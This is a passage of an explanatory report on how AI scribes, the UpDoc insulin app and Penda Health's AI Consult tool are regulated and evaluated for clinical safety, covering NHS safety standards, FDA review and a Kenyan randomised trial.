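If doctors catch only a tenth of the omissions, the figure is 90. Few of these patients would come to harm, since most would never be prescribed the drug or would mention the allergy again. But the practices can't know how many omissions their doctors catch without testing doctors and scribe together, and automation bias could make the number low. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes research from 2026 in which clinicians reported sometimes not recognising their own notes, and a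 clinician who doesn't remember the conversation is unlikely to notice what the note left out.

The safety case report then has to include an argument that the residual risk is acceptable, with evidence such as the maker's allergy tests and pilot results. If the monthly checks later show more omissions than expected, the officer should reopen the entry and may have to advise the practices to stop using the scribe.

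Two competent people could fill in the log differently. Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* that users interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many ways. In this example, an officer who counted the doctor's review as an existing control could start with a lower likelihood, and the new controls would then seem to reduce the risk by less.

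### What doctors found in the drafts

A safety case needs measured error rates. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows how the maker of an AI scribe can get them. The researchers all worked for Tortus, which makes one. In most of their 18 experiments, they gave transcripts of consultations to GPT-4 and varied its instructions or the steps it followed. Each experiment produced 25 notes, 450 in total.

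Fifty doctors checked the notes. Two of them compared each sentence of a note with the transcript to find hallucinations (statements the transcript did not support). They also checked the transcript for relevant details that the note left out, which were counted as omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

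The doctors checked 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 191, or 1.47%. The team sorted these into four types:

| Type | What the model did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added something that nobody said | 82 |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Gave a cause that nobody had stated | 20 |

Of the 191, 84 (44%) were major. The doctors also judged that the notes had omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and that 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. About a third of the major omissions concerned the patient's background, which includes past illnesses, medication and allergies.

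Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A safety case that covered only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes. The average note had 12,999 ÷ 450 = 28.9 sentences, so the expected number of hallucinations per note is 28.9 × 0.0147 = 0.42. Dividing the other totals by 450 gives:

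| | Average per note | In 25 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.42 | 11 |
| Major hallucinations | 0.19 | 5 |
| Omissions | 3.8 | 95 |
| Major omissions | 0.64 | 16 |

A doctor who saw 25 patients in a day would therefore have to catch about 21 major errors. This assumes that real notes are as long as those in the study and that the scribe makes errors at the same rate.

If we assume that each sentence is equally likely to contain a hallucination, regardless of the others, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9). In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would mean that fewer notes contain hallucinations but some contain several.

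These averages combine good designs with bad ones, so they don't describe any product that a hospital could buy. A single failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and another experiment tested notes that clinicians had written. The omission rate is a share of all sentences in the transcript, including small talk that no note should contain, so the share of relevant sentences left out must have been higher than 3.45%.

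### Changing the prompt and the workflow

The differences between experiments are more useful to a maker than the averages. Each figure below is a total for 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific prompt | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Refined instructions for a structured note | 4 → 3 (major and minor) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

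In the more specific prompt, the team told the model to record important negatives, such as the absence of a fever, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. They also removed the statement that every decision was "life or death". They changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear which changes helped.

Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and the team rejected this change before the safety assessment. Because a change that seems sensible can increase errors, a maker needs to repeat the tests whenever it alters the prompt, the workflow or the model.

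Finding no major omissions in 25 notes, as in the table, is not enough to establish that a scribe is safe. Even if one note in nine had a major omission, a sample of 25 would contain none about 5% of the time. An evaluator would need to find no major omissions in about 300 notes to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% have one. A 1% rate would still mean 1,000 affected notes a year for the practices in the earlier example, although Asgari and colleagues class the likelihood of an error as "very low" below that rate.

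The team also repeatedly revised its prompts using the same consultations, so the best prompts may work less well on new consultations. Most of the consultations were mock ones. The model worked from finished transcripts, so the error rates exclude speech recognition errors.

Evidence on how AI notes compare with doctors' notes is mixed. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. Notes generated with their best structured prompt averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions. But when they asked clinicians to write notes, those notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

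*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested a model on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. A hospital must therefore rely mainly on the maker's tests and its own.

### NHS England's warning

NHS England, the body that runs the health service, published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. In it, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025).

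On 9 June, NHS England sent out a notice about AI note-taking products that did not comply with its standards but were "still being widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* reports that NHS England told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with the suppliers. NHS England also warned that the local organisation or the individual clinician would be liable for using such a product.

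In January 2026 NHS England opened a register of suppliers, which has since grown to 30. Suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so being listed does not mean that a product is approved. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* says that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance. The third version of the guidance, from August 2026, tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It limits pilots to four months and says that a pilot does not exempt a supplier from the rules. NHS England was still developing the template hazard logs and safety cases that would help a small practice do this work.

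### When a scribe is a medical device

The 2025 notice required scribes to have Class 1 medical device status, according to Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026). In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, took a narrower view of which scribes count as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters, or suggest codes for terms that someone actually used, and a clinician reviews the result. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or orders tests on its own is a device.

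Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its maker's claims as well as its functions. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a summary is never neutral, because the model selects what is important enough to include. The college expects more responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and hospitals. The industry group techUK welcomed the regulatory clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

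The omission figures support the physicians' point that a summary can affect treatment without recommending anything. The change removes less outside checking than it may seem to, because only devices in Class IIa and above need independent certification. The bigger loss comes after sale, because makers of ordinary scribes now have no duty under device law to monitor their products or report serious incidents to the MHRA, as device makers must. DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not a scribe is a device, so more now depends on the safety case.

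### Does a safety case change the decision?

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to justify a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

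The NHS has some of the same conditions. A maker that wants to sell a scribe writes its own safety case, and a hospital may start its half of the safety work after managers have announced the purchase. Safehand's *What is DCB 0129?* says that a maker's set of safety documents often exceeds 30,000 words, which a small practice is unlikely to read closely.

The strongest evidence comes from *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report on hospital prescribing software by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to NHS patients. HSSIB found that manufacturers assess their own compliance with the two safety standards and that nobody enforces the standards nationally. Some hospitals lacked the skills to check the manufacturers' work, and some safety officers lacked the time. The report does not cover AI scribes, but the same standards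 apply to them.

Defenders of the standards can point to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, which held 11 focus groups in 2025. All 11 groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. Many participants made software or worked as safety officers, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also called for stronger checks on compliance.

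A written safety case gives other people something to test. A hospital that reads "very low" in a maker's log can ask how many notes the maker checked, and 25 would be too few. Testing can also change a decision, as it did when the Tortus team dropped the fact-extraction step. But the company had to be willing to reject its own design, and a hospital can't count on every supplier to do the same. It would help if the hospital set a maximum acceptable error rate before seeing any results and had someone outside the company check a sample of notes. HSSIB recommends outside assurance for prescribing software, and wants the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to consider whether they keep complying with DCB0160.

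NHS England is now revising both standards, which it acknowledges do not adequately address the risks of AI. Its public consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The law currently requires NHS bodies only to "have regard to" the 2018 versions, although the standard NHS contract requires them to comply. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow new versions to make compliance mandatory and to bind suppliers directly.

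Evidence about harm to patients will take longer. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announced an investigation in August 2026 after finding that hospitals' adoption of scribes was outpacing understanding of the risks, and that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents might miss them. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

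## An insulin app and the FDA's review before sale

An English hospital that buys an AI scribe relies largely on the maker's account of the product's safety. In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. On 23 December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an app that tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The company announced the clearance six months later and called the app the first medical software of its kind with language models that patients use directly, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Yet the FDA's published account of its review does not mention a language model.

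### How the app sets a dose

Someone who starts taking insulin usually has to adjust the dose over several weeks until their blood glucose settles in a target range. Too little insulin leaves glucose high. Too much can cause hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person may pass out or even die. UpDoc makes these adjustments between appointments. The clearance letter and company summary published by the FDA (2025) describe a system with three parts:

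1. A clinician uses a web portal to set the plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range, the rules for changing the dose, and what to do about symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms. They can type these in, connect a glucose meter, or tell a conversational program called the UpDoc Agent by voice or chat.
3. A separate program applies the clinician's rules and calculates the dose, and the app passes it on to the patient.

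The calculation is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* confirms that the language model handles only the conversation. The FDA documents do not identify the model. In 2024 the company was using several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google, according to press coverage cited in Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.

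### What the separation protects against

Suppose a patient takes 20 units a day, and the plan adds 2 units whenever the last three morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL. The readings are 124, 128 and 115, an average of 122, so the dose should stay the same. If the software records "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 134 and the dose rises to 22 units. The patient gets only 2 units they didn't need, whereas a language model that chose the dose itself could in principle produce any number.

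UpDoc also limits each change to 20% by default, or 4 units in this example, although the clinician can set a different limit. This gives less protection against repeated errors, because a plan can allow an increase as often as every three days. Five increases of 20% would take the dose from 20 units to about 50 in 15 days, and the maximum dose may then be the only remaining limit. It is therefore more worrying if the software consistently misinterprets an accent than if it makes an occasional mistake.

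Some errors are dangerous even if they barely change the dose. A patient with a reading of 60 needs sugar quickly, and UpDoc can tell patients to eat something sweet. If the software records the reading as 160, the patient may get no warning.

Symptoms raise the same problem. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the agent records the symptom. If someone says they were "a bit shaky last night, but fine now", the agent could log that they had no symptoms. Innolitics argues that the main risk in this kind of design is that the model extracts the wrong facts, since it doesn't invent the dose.

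The agent also tells patients their new instructions, so it could misstate a dose that the rules calculated correctly. Neither FDA document explains how the app prevents this. Displaying the calculated dose on screen would help patients catch such an error, and a connected meter avoids misheard readings, but neither measure addresses missed symptoms.

### What the FDA reviewed

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For most devices in Class III, the riskiest, the maker must show that the device is safe and effective. Most Class II devices can take a shorter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate can use a third route, De Novo, which creates a new category with its own requirements.

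The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route 85 days after receiving the application. The predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes.

| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to enter data | Keypad or connected meter | Keypad, connected device, chat or voice |
| Uses symptoms | No | Yes |
| Usual limit on one dose change | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans | 20% unless the clinician sets another limit |
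| How often the dose can rise | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
| Insulins supported | 11 | 14 |

The FDA's six-page *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* is the main public record of the agency's reasoning. Its comparison with d-Nav lists only one difference, the insulins supported. The company's own summary, however, lists voice and chat entry as a key difference.

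The FDA accepted usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely, but it does not report how many people took part or what mistakes they made. It also accepted the software documentation, which included a risk analysis, cybersecurity measures and evidence of testing across the expected uses. The entries under "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies" are both "Not applicable", and the company wrote in its summary that "No clinical testing was performed."

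The company may well have tested the agent as part of its software testing. But a hospital can't learn from the public record how often the agent gets a reading wrong. If the agent got 1 reading in 100 wrong, a patient who reported one reading a day would have three or four wrong readings a year.

This light review is defensible because UpDoc's dosing rules do much the same job as d-Nav's, engineers can test fixed rules thoroughly, and a clinician sets the limits. But the part of UpDoc that differs most from d-Nav has the least public evidence. The device category adds little to the review, because drug dose calculators fall under a regulation written for lung-function calculators. Innolitics notes that the category has no detailed list of controls like those in many newer categories.

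It is also unclear whether the FDA thinks it cleared a generative AI device. After UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. One possible explanation is that the FDA sees the device as a dose calculator and the conversation as a way of entering data.

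### The earlier Stanford trial

Stanford researchers had already tested the idea in a randomised trial, which Innolitics describes as the product's clinical origin. The trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results in December 2023. The 32 participants had type 2 diabetes and needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Half used a voice app on a smart speaker for eight weeks, and the rest had usual care. In the voice app group, 13 of 16 reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of 16 in the usual care group.

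This is encouraging evidence that frequent automated adjustment works better than waiting for appointments. But the trial was too small to reveal uncommon harms. If the app had injured one patient in 20, there would still have been a 44% chance of no injuries among 16 people. The trial also ended a year before the company publicly described a product built on language models, so it provides no evidence of how reliably those models record what patients say.

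Neither of the FDA's public documents mentions the trial. The company stated that it performed no clinical testing, which suggests that it did not use the trial as evidence when seeking clearance.

### Changes approved in advance

Software changes often, and a company normally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan is a list of future changes that the FDA approves in advance, with the tests each must pass. The company can then make those changes without a new application.

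The FDA cleared such a plan along with UpDoc. Its decision summary refers to six categories of change but numbers only five, and the company's summary also has five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range, the number of readings in an average, the maximum dose a clinician can set, what counts as a symptom of hypoglycaemia |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, updated dosing ranges |
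| Dosing features | Counting carbohydrates, sliding scales that link the dose to the current reading |
| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, a new layout |
| Ways to enter data | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitors, voice commands |

Before releasing any of these changes, UpDoc must run automated tests of the software's individual parts, how they work together, and whether existing functions still work. Every test must pass. The dosing logic must stay deterministic and the core clinical decisions must not change. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Correct conversion matters because many countries measure glucose in mmol/L, and a reading of 7 mmol/L equals 126 mg/dL. Under the plan, clinical experts must also review changes, and the company must check usability where the risk warrants it and tell users what has changed.

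These conditions suit fixed rules but are less informative about speech, because people can say the same thing in many ways. A voice feature could pass testing without an error and still mishear patients in use. Adding Mandarin may change the app's menus only slightly but affect spoken conversations much more. The plan mentions new languages only for patient instructions and the app's interface, and does not specify whether the agent would have to pass separate tests in each language.

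The list also leaves out replacing or updating the language model. The company would have to judge whether such a change could significantly affect safety, and apply again if so. The FDA published guidance on change plans for AI devices in August 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency wants plans for generative features to define how far a model's parameters can shift without a new application, and to include monitoring for drift and bias. UpDoc's published plan has no such limits for its agent.

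### Two measures of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The paper proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low risk. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor is riskier, but less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment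 for a stroke.

UpDoc belongs in the second position on the first axis because it directs action. It tells patients what dose to take, and no clinician approves each change, but patients still inject the insulin themselves. On the second axis, it belongs near the severe end because too much insulin can kill. The FDA's examples support this placement, since they put advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid.

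A lower position would be hard to justify on the grounds that the language model only collects data and the clinician has set limits on the dose. The limits reduce the harm a wrong entry can cause, but the clinician set them before the conversation and can't use them to tell whether today's reading is right. The FDA also wants to evaluate the finished product as patients use it, so a company could not have the model judged separately from the doses that depend on it.

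Two other points in the paper would affect an app like this. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It also notes that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually move toward telling the user what to do. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the app added "talk to your doctor" to it.

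### Testing software like a doctor

No test can cover everything a patient might say. The FDA points out that doctors can't be tested on every case either, so medicine relies on exams, supervised practice and periodic checks. The agency suggests assessing generative AI devices in a similar way, starting with benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) in four areas. The examples below apply them to an insulin app.

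| Area | What a test might check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the app reacts when a patient mentions fainting, and refuses to give advice outside its purpose |
| Clinical skill | Whether it records doses and units correctly, and asks again when an answer is unclear |
| Generalisability | Whether it works equally well across accents and dialects, and when a patient rephrases an answer |
| Multi-step action | Whether it notices that a connected meter has failed |

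The people who grade the answers should be independent of the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule if another language model did the grading. It also warns that public benchmarks can be misleading, since a model's training data may have included the questions.

The second step, clinical confirmation, would check whether the device works in practice. The options are testing it on past patient data, running it silently, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, and running a prospective study. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

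UpDoc could not run entirely silently because it has to talk to patients to collect data. A clinic could instead have patients report their readings to the agent while a clinician continued to set the dose, then compare the agent's records with the memory in each patient's glucose meter. This would measure how often the agent recorded readings incorrectly, with little risk to anyone.

The proposal doesn't specify how well a device must perform to pass. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device regulation specialist objects that the proposal doesn't explain how makers should derive pass marks for software whose outputs vary. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. An insulin app is easier to assess in one respect, because a glucose reading is either right or wrong.

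### Monitoring and other companies' models

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of such studies can bankrupt a company before it has a product to sell. Innolitics' clients would benefit from the change, but the first argument is sound, as the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 showed. However, the first patients bear the extra risk, and later patients depend on vendors to act on what monitoring finds. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York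 University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening".

The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. Lenz is doubtful about a wider change because the agency has previously offered to accept later evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

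Monitoring is especially important when a device depends on another company's model, because an update to that model may change how the device behaves. The device's maker can reduce this risk by signing a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates, and by rerunning its tests regularly. The FDA is considering several ways to handle such changes, from having the maker document them internally to requiring approval before they take effect.

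It also proposes a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially give the FDA information such as where a model's training data came from and how the model fails on health questions. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications but would still have to show that their own product works. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

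### What companies and clinicians want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, broadly accepts the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place similar products differently. It opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It also prefers testing specific tasks to testing "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability that the software may not have.

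The Chamber is right that a general score could mislead, because an app might answer questions about diabetes well and still record "fifteen" as "fifty". The Chamber's objection about patients is weaker in UpDoc's case, because a newly diagnosed patient might accept a sudden rise in the recorded glucose that a nurse might question.

Provider groups are more concerned with who is held responsible for errors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. British physicians raised a similar concern about AI scribes.

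Some critics think the paper covers too little. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's remit, though many people ask them for medical advice. Others doubt that the FDA has enough authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes lawyers' questions about the agency's power over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors, and Utah already lets AI systems issue some prescriptions.

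### Guidance still to come

Formal rules for generative AI may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington adds that the new paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require or how the grid fits with the three existing device classes.

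The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices also appears to be unfinished. In January 2025 the agency issued a draft on managing these devices throughout their life and what to include in an application. Two industry groups, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a comprehensive revision, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, but that guidance may not be a final version of this draft.

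Some software that supports health professionals' decisions is exempt from FDA review under US law, and the FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Arnold & Porter explains that the agency considers whether the software supports the professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently check the basis for a recommendation. The discussion paper leaves this policy unchanged. UpDoc could not use the exemption because it gives instructions to patients, but a tool that suggested the same dose to a doctor and showed the basis for it might qualify.

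## A language model in Kenyan clinics, from pilot to randomised trial

AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Kenya, has much more published evidence behind it than UpDoc. Researchers have reviewed its advice, counted errors with and without it, and tested it in a randomised trial with nearly 10,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that their patients had better outcomes.

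### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently. Officers treat everything from babies' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no senior doctor to ask.

In February 2024 Penda added a button to its record software that let officers ask a language model for feedback on a case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues of Penda and OpenAI, reports that officers used the button in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Version 2, introduced in January 2025, therefore runs in the background. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription and moves on, the software sends the notes, without the patient's identity,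 to GPT-4o. A green tick means there are no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the plan.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

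Penda adapted the model through prompts rather than retraining it. The prompts contain summaries of Kenyan guidelines, information about local diseases and Penda's own procedures, and examples of what should count as red, yellow or green. They took a lot of trial and error. Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that officers could not realistically fill, so Penda relaxed those criteria but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Penda also first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

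Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. Ethics committees and health authorities approved the research, but no agency reviewed the product the way the FDA reviewed UpDoc.

### How often the advice was harmful

Penda's own staff checked 100 of version 1's responses and found none that were harmful, which helped persuade the company to go further. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring review, in which 30 Kenyan physicians assessed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the responses fitted local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, most often about medication.

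If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include no harmful ones only about 0.03% of the time, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards. The physicians had major safety concerns about only 37 responses (2.5%), and at that rate about 8% of random samples of 100 would include no such responses.

Some errors came from a poor fit with local practice. The model read "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

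The most worrying result was that harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), whereas officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison probably exaggerates any automation bias. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major concerns, they found that in most of them the model had failed to correct a mistake already in the notes. An officer who then changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations, so inertia may explain much of both figures.

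Penda's follow-up found no patient injured by the advice. The review covers only version 1, which officers had to choose to consult, and it came out after the trial of version 2 had ended.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two halves over 39,849 visits, though the paper's figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the reductions in the paper.

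| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large gains for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. But the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, an unusually high rate. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that this baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a treatment error had occurred, with pairs scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

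A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note in the AI group was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fuller descriptions of the same care. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a 19% to 22% reduction in treatment errors, larger than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be because officers had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

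The gains also depended on how managers supported officers in using the tool. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the software recorded its alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%.

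The silent alerts also helped Penda investigate when something went wrong. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have the tool. The software had silently raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the model recommended oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen them.

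When staff phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

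### The randomised trial

PATH (2025), a global health nonprofit, announced a separate trial that March to test whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and repeat visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

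The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They did not randomise individual patients, because an officer who used the tool for one patient might apply its advice to the next. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 9,691 patients took part.

Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patients' groups, judged each reported event.

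| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The researchers compared the groups using an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure with AI divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. The raw ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08, which is slightly worse with AI. Adjusting for clinic and officer lowered the ratio to 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted odds of failure were therefore 23% lower with AI, but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

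### Why the adjusted result points the other way

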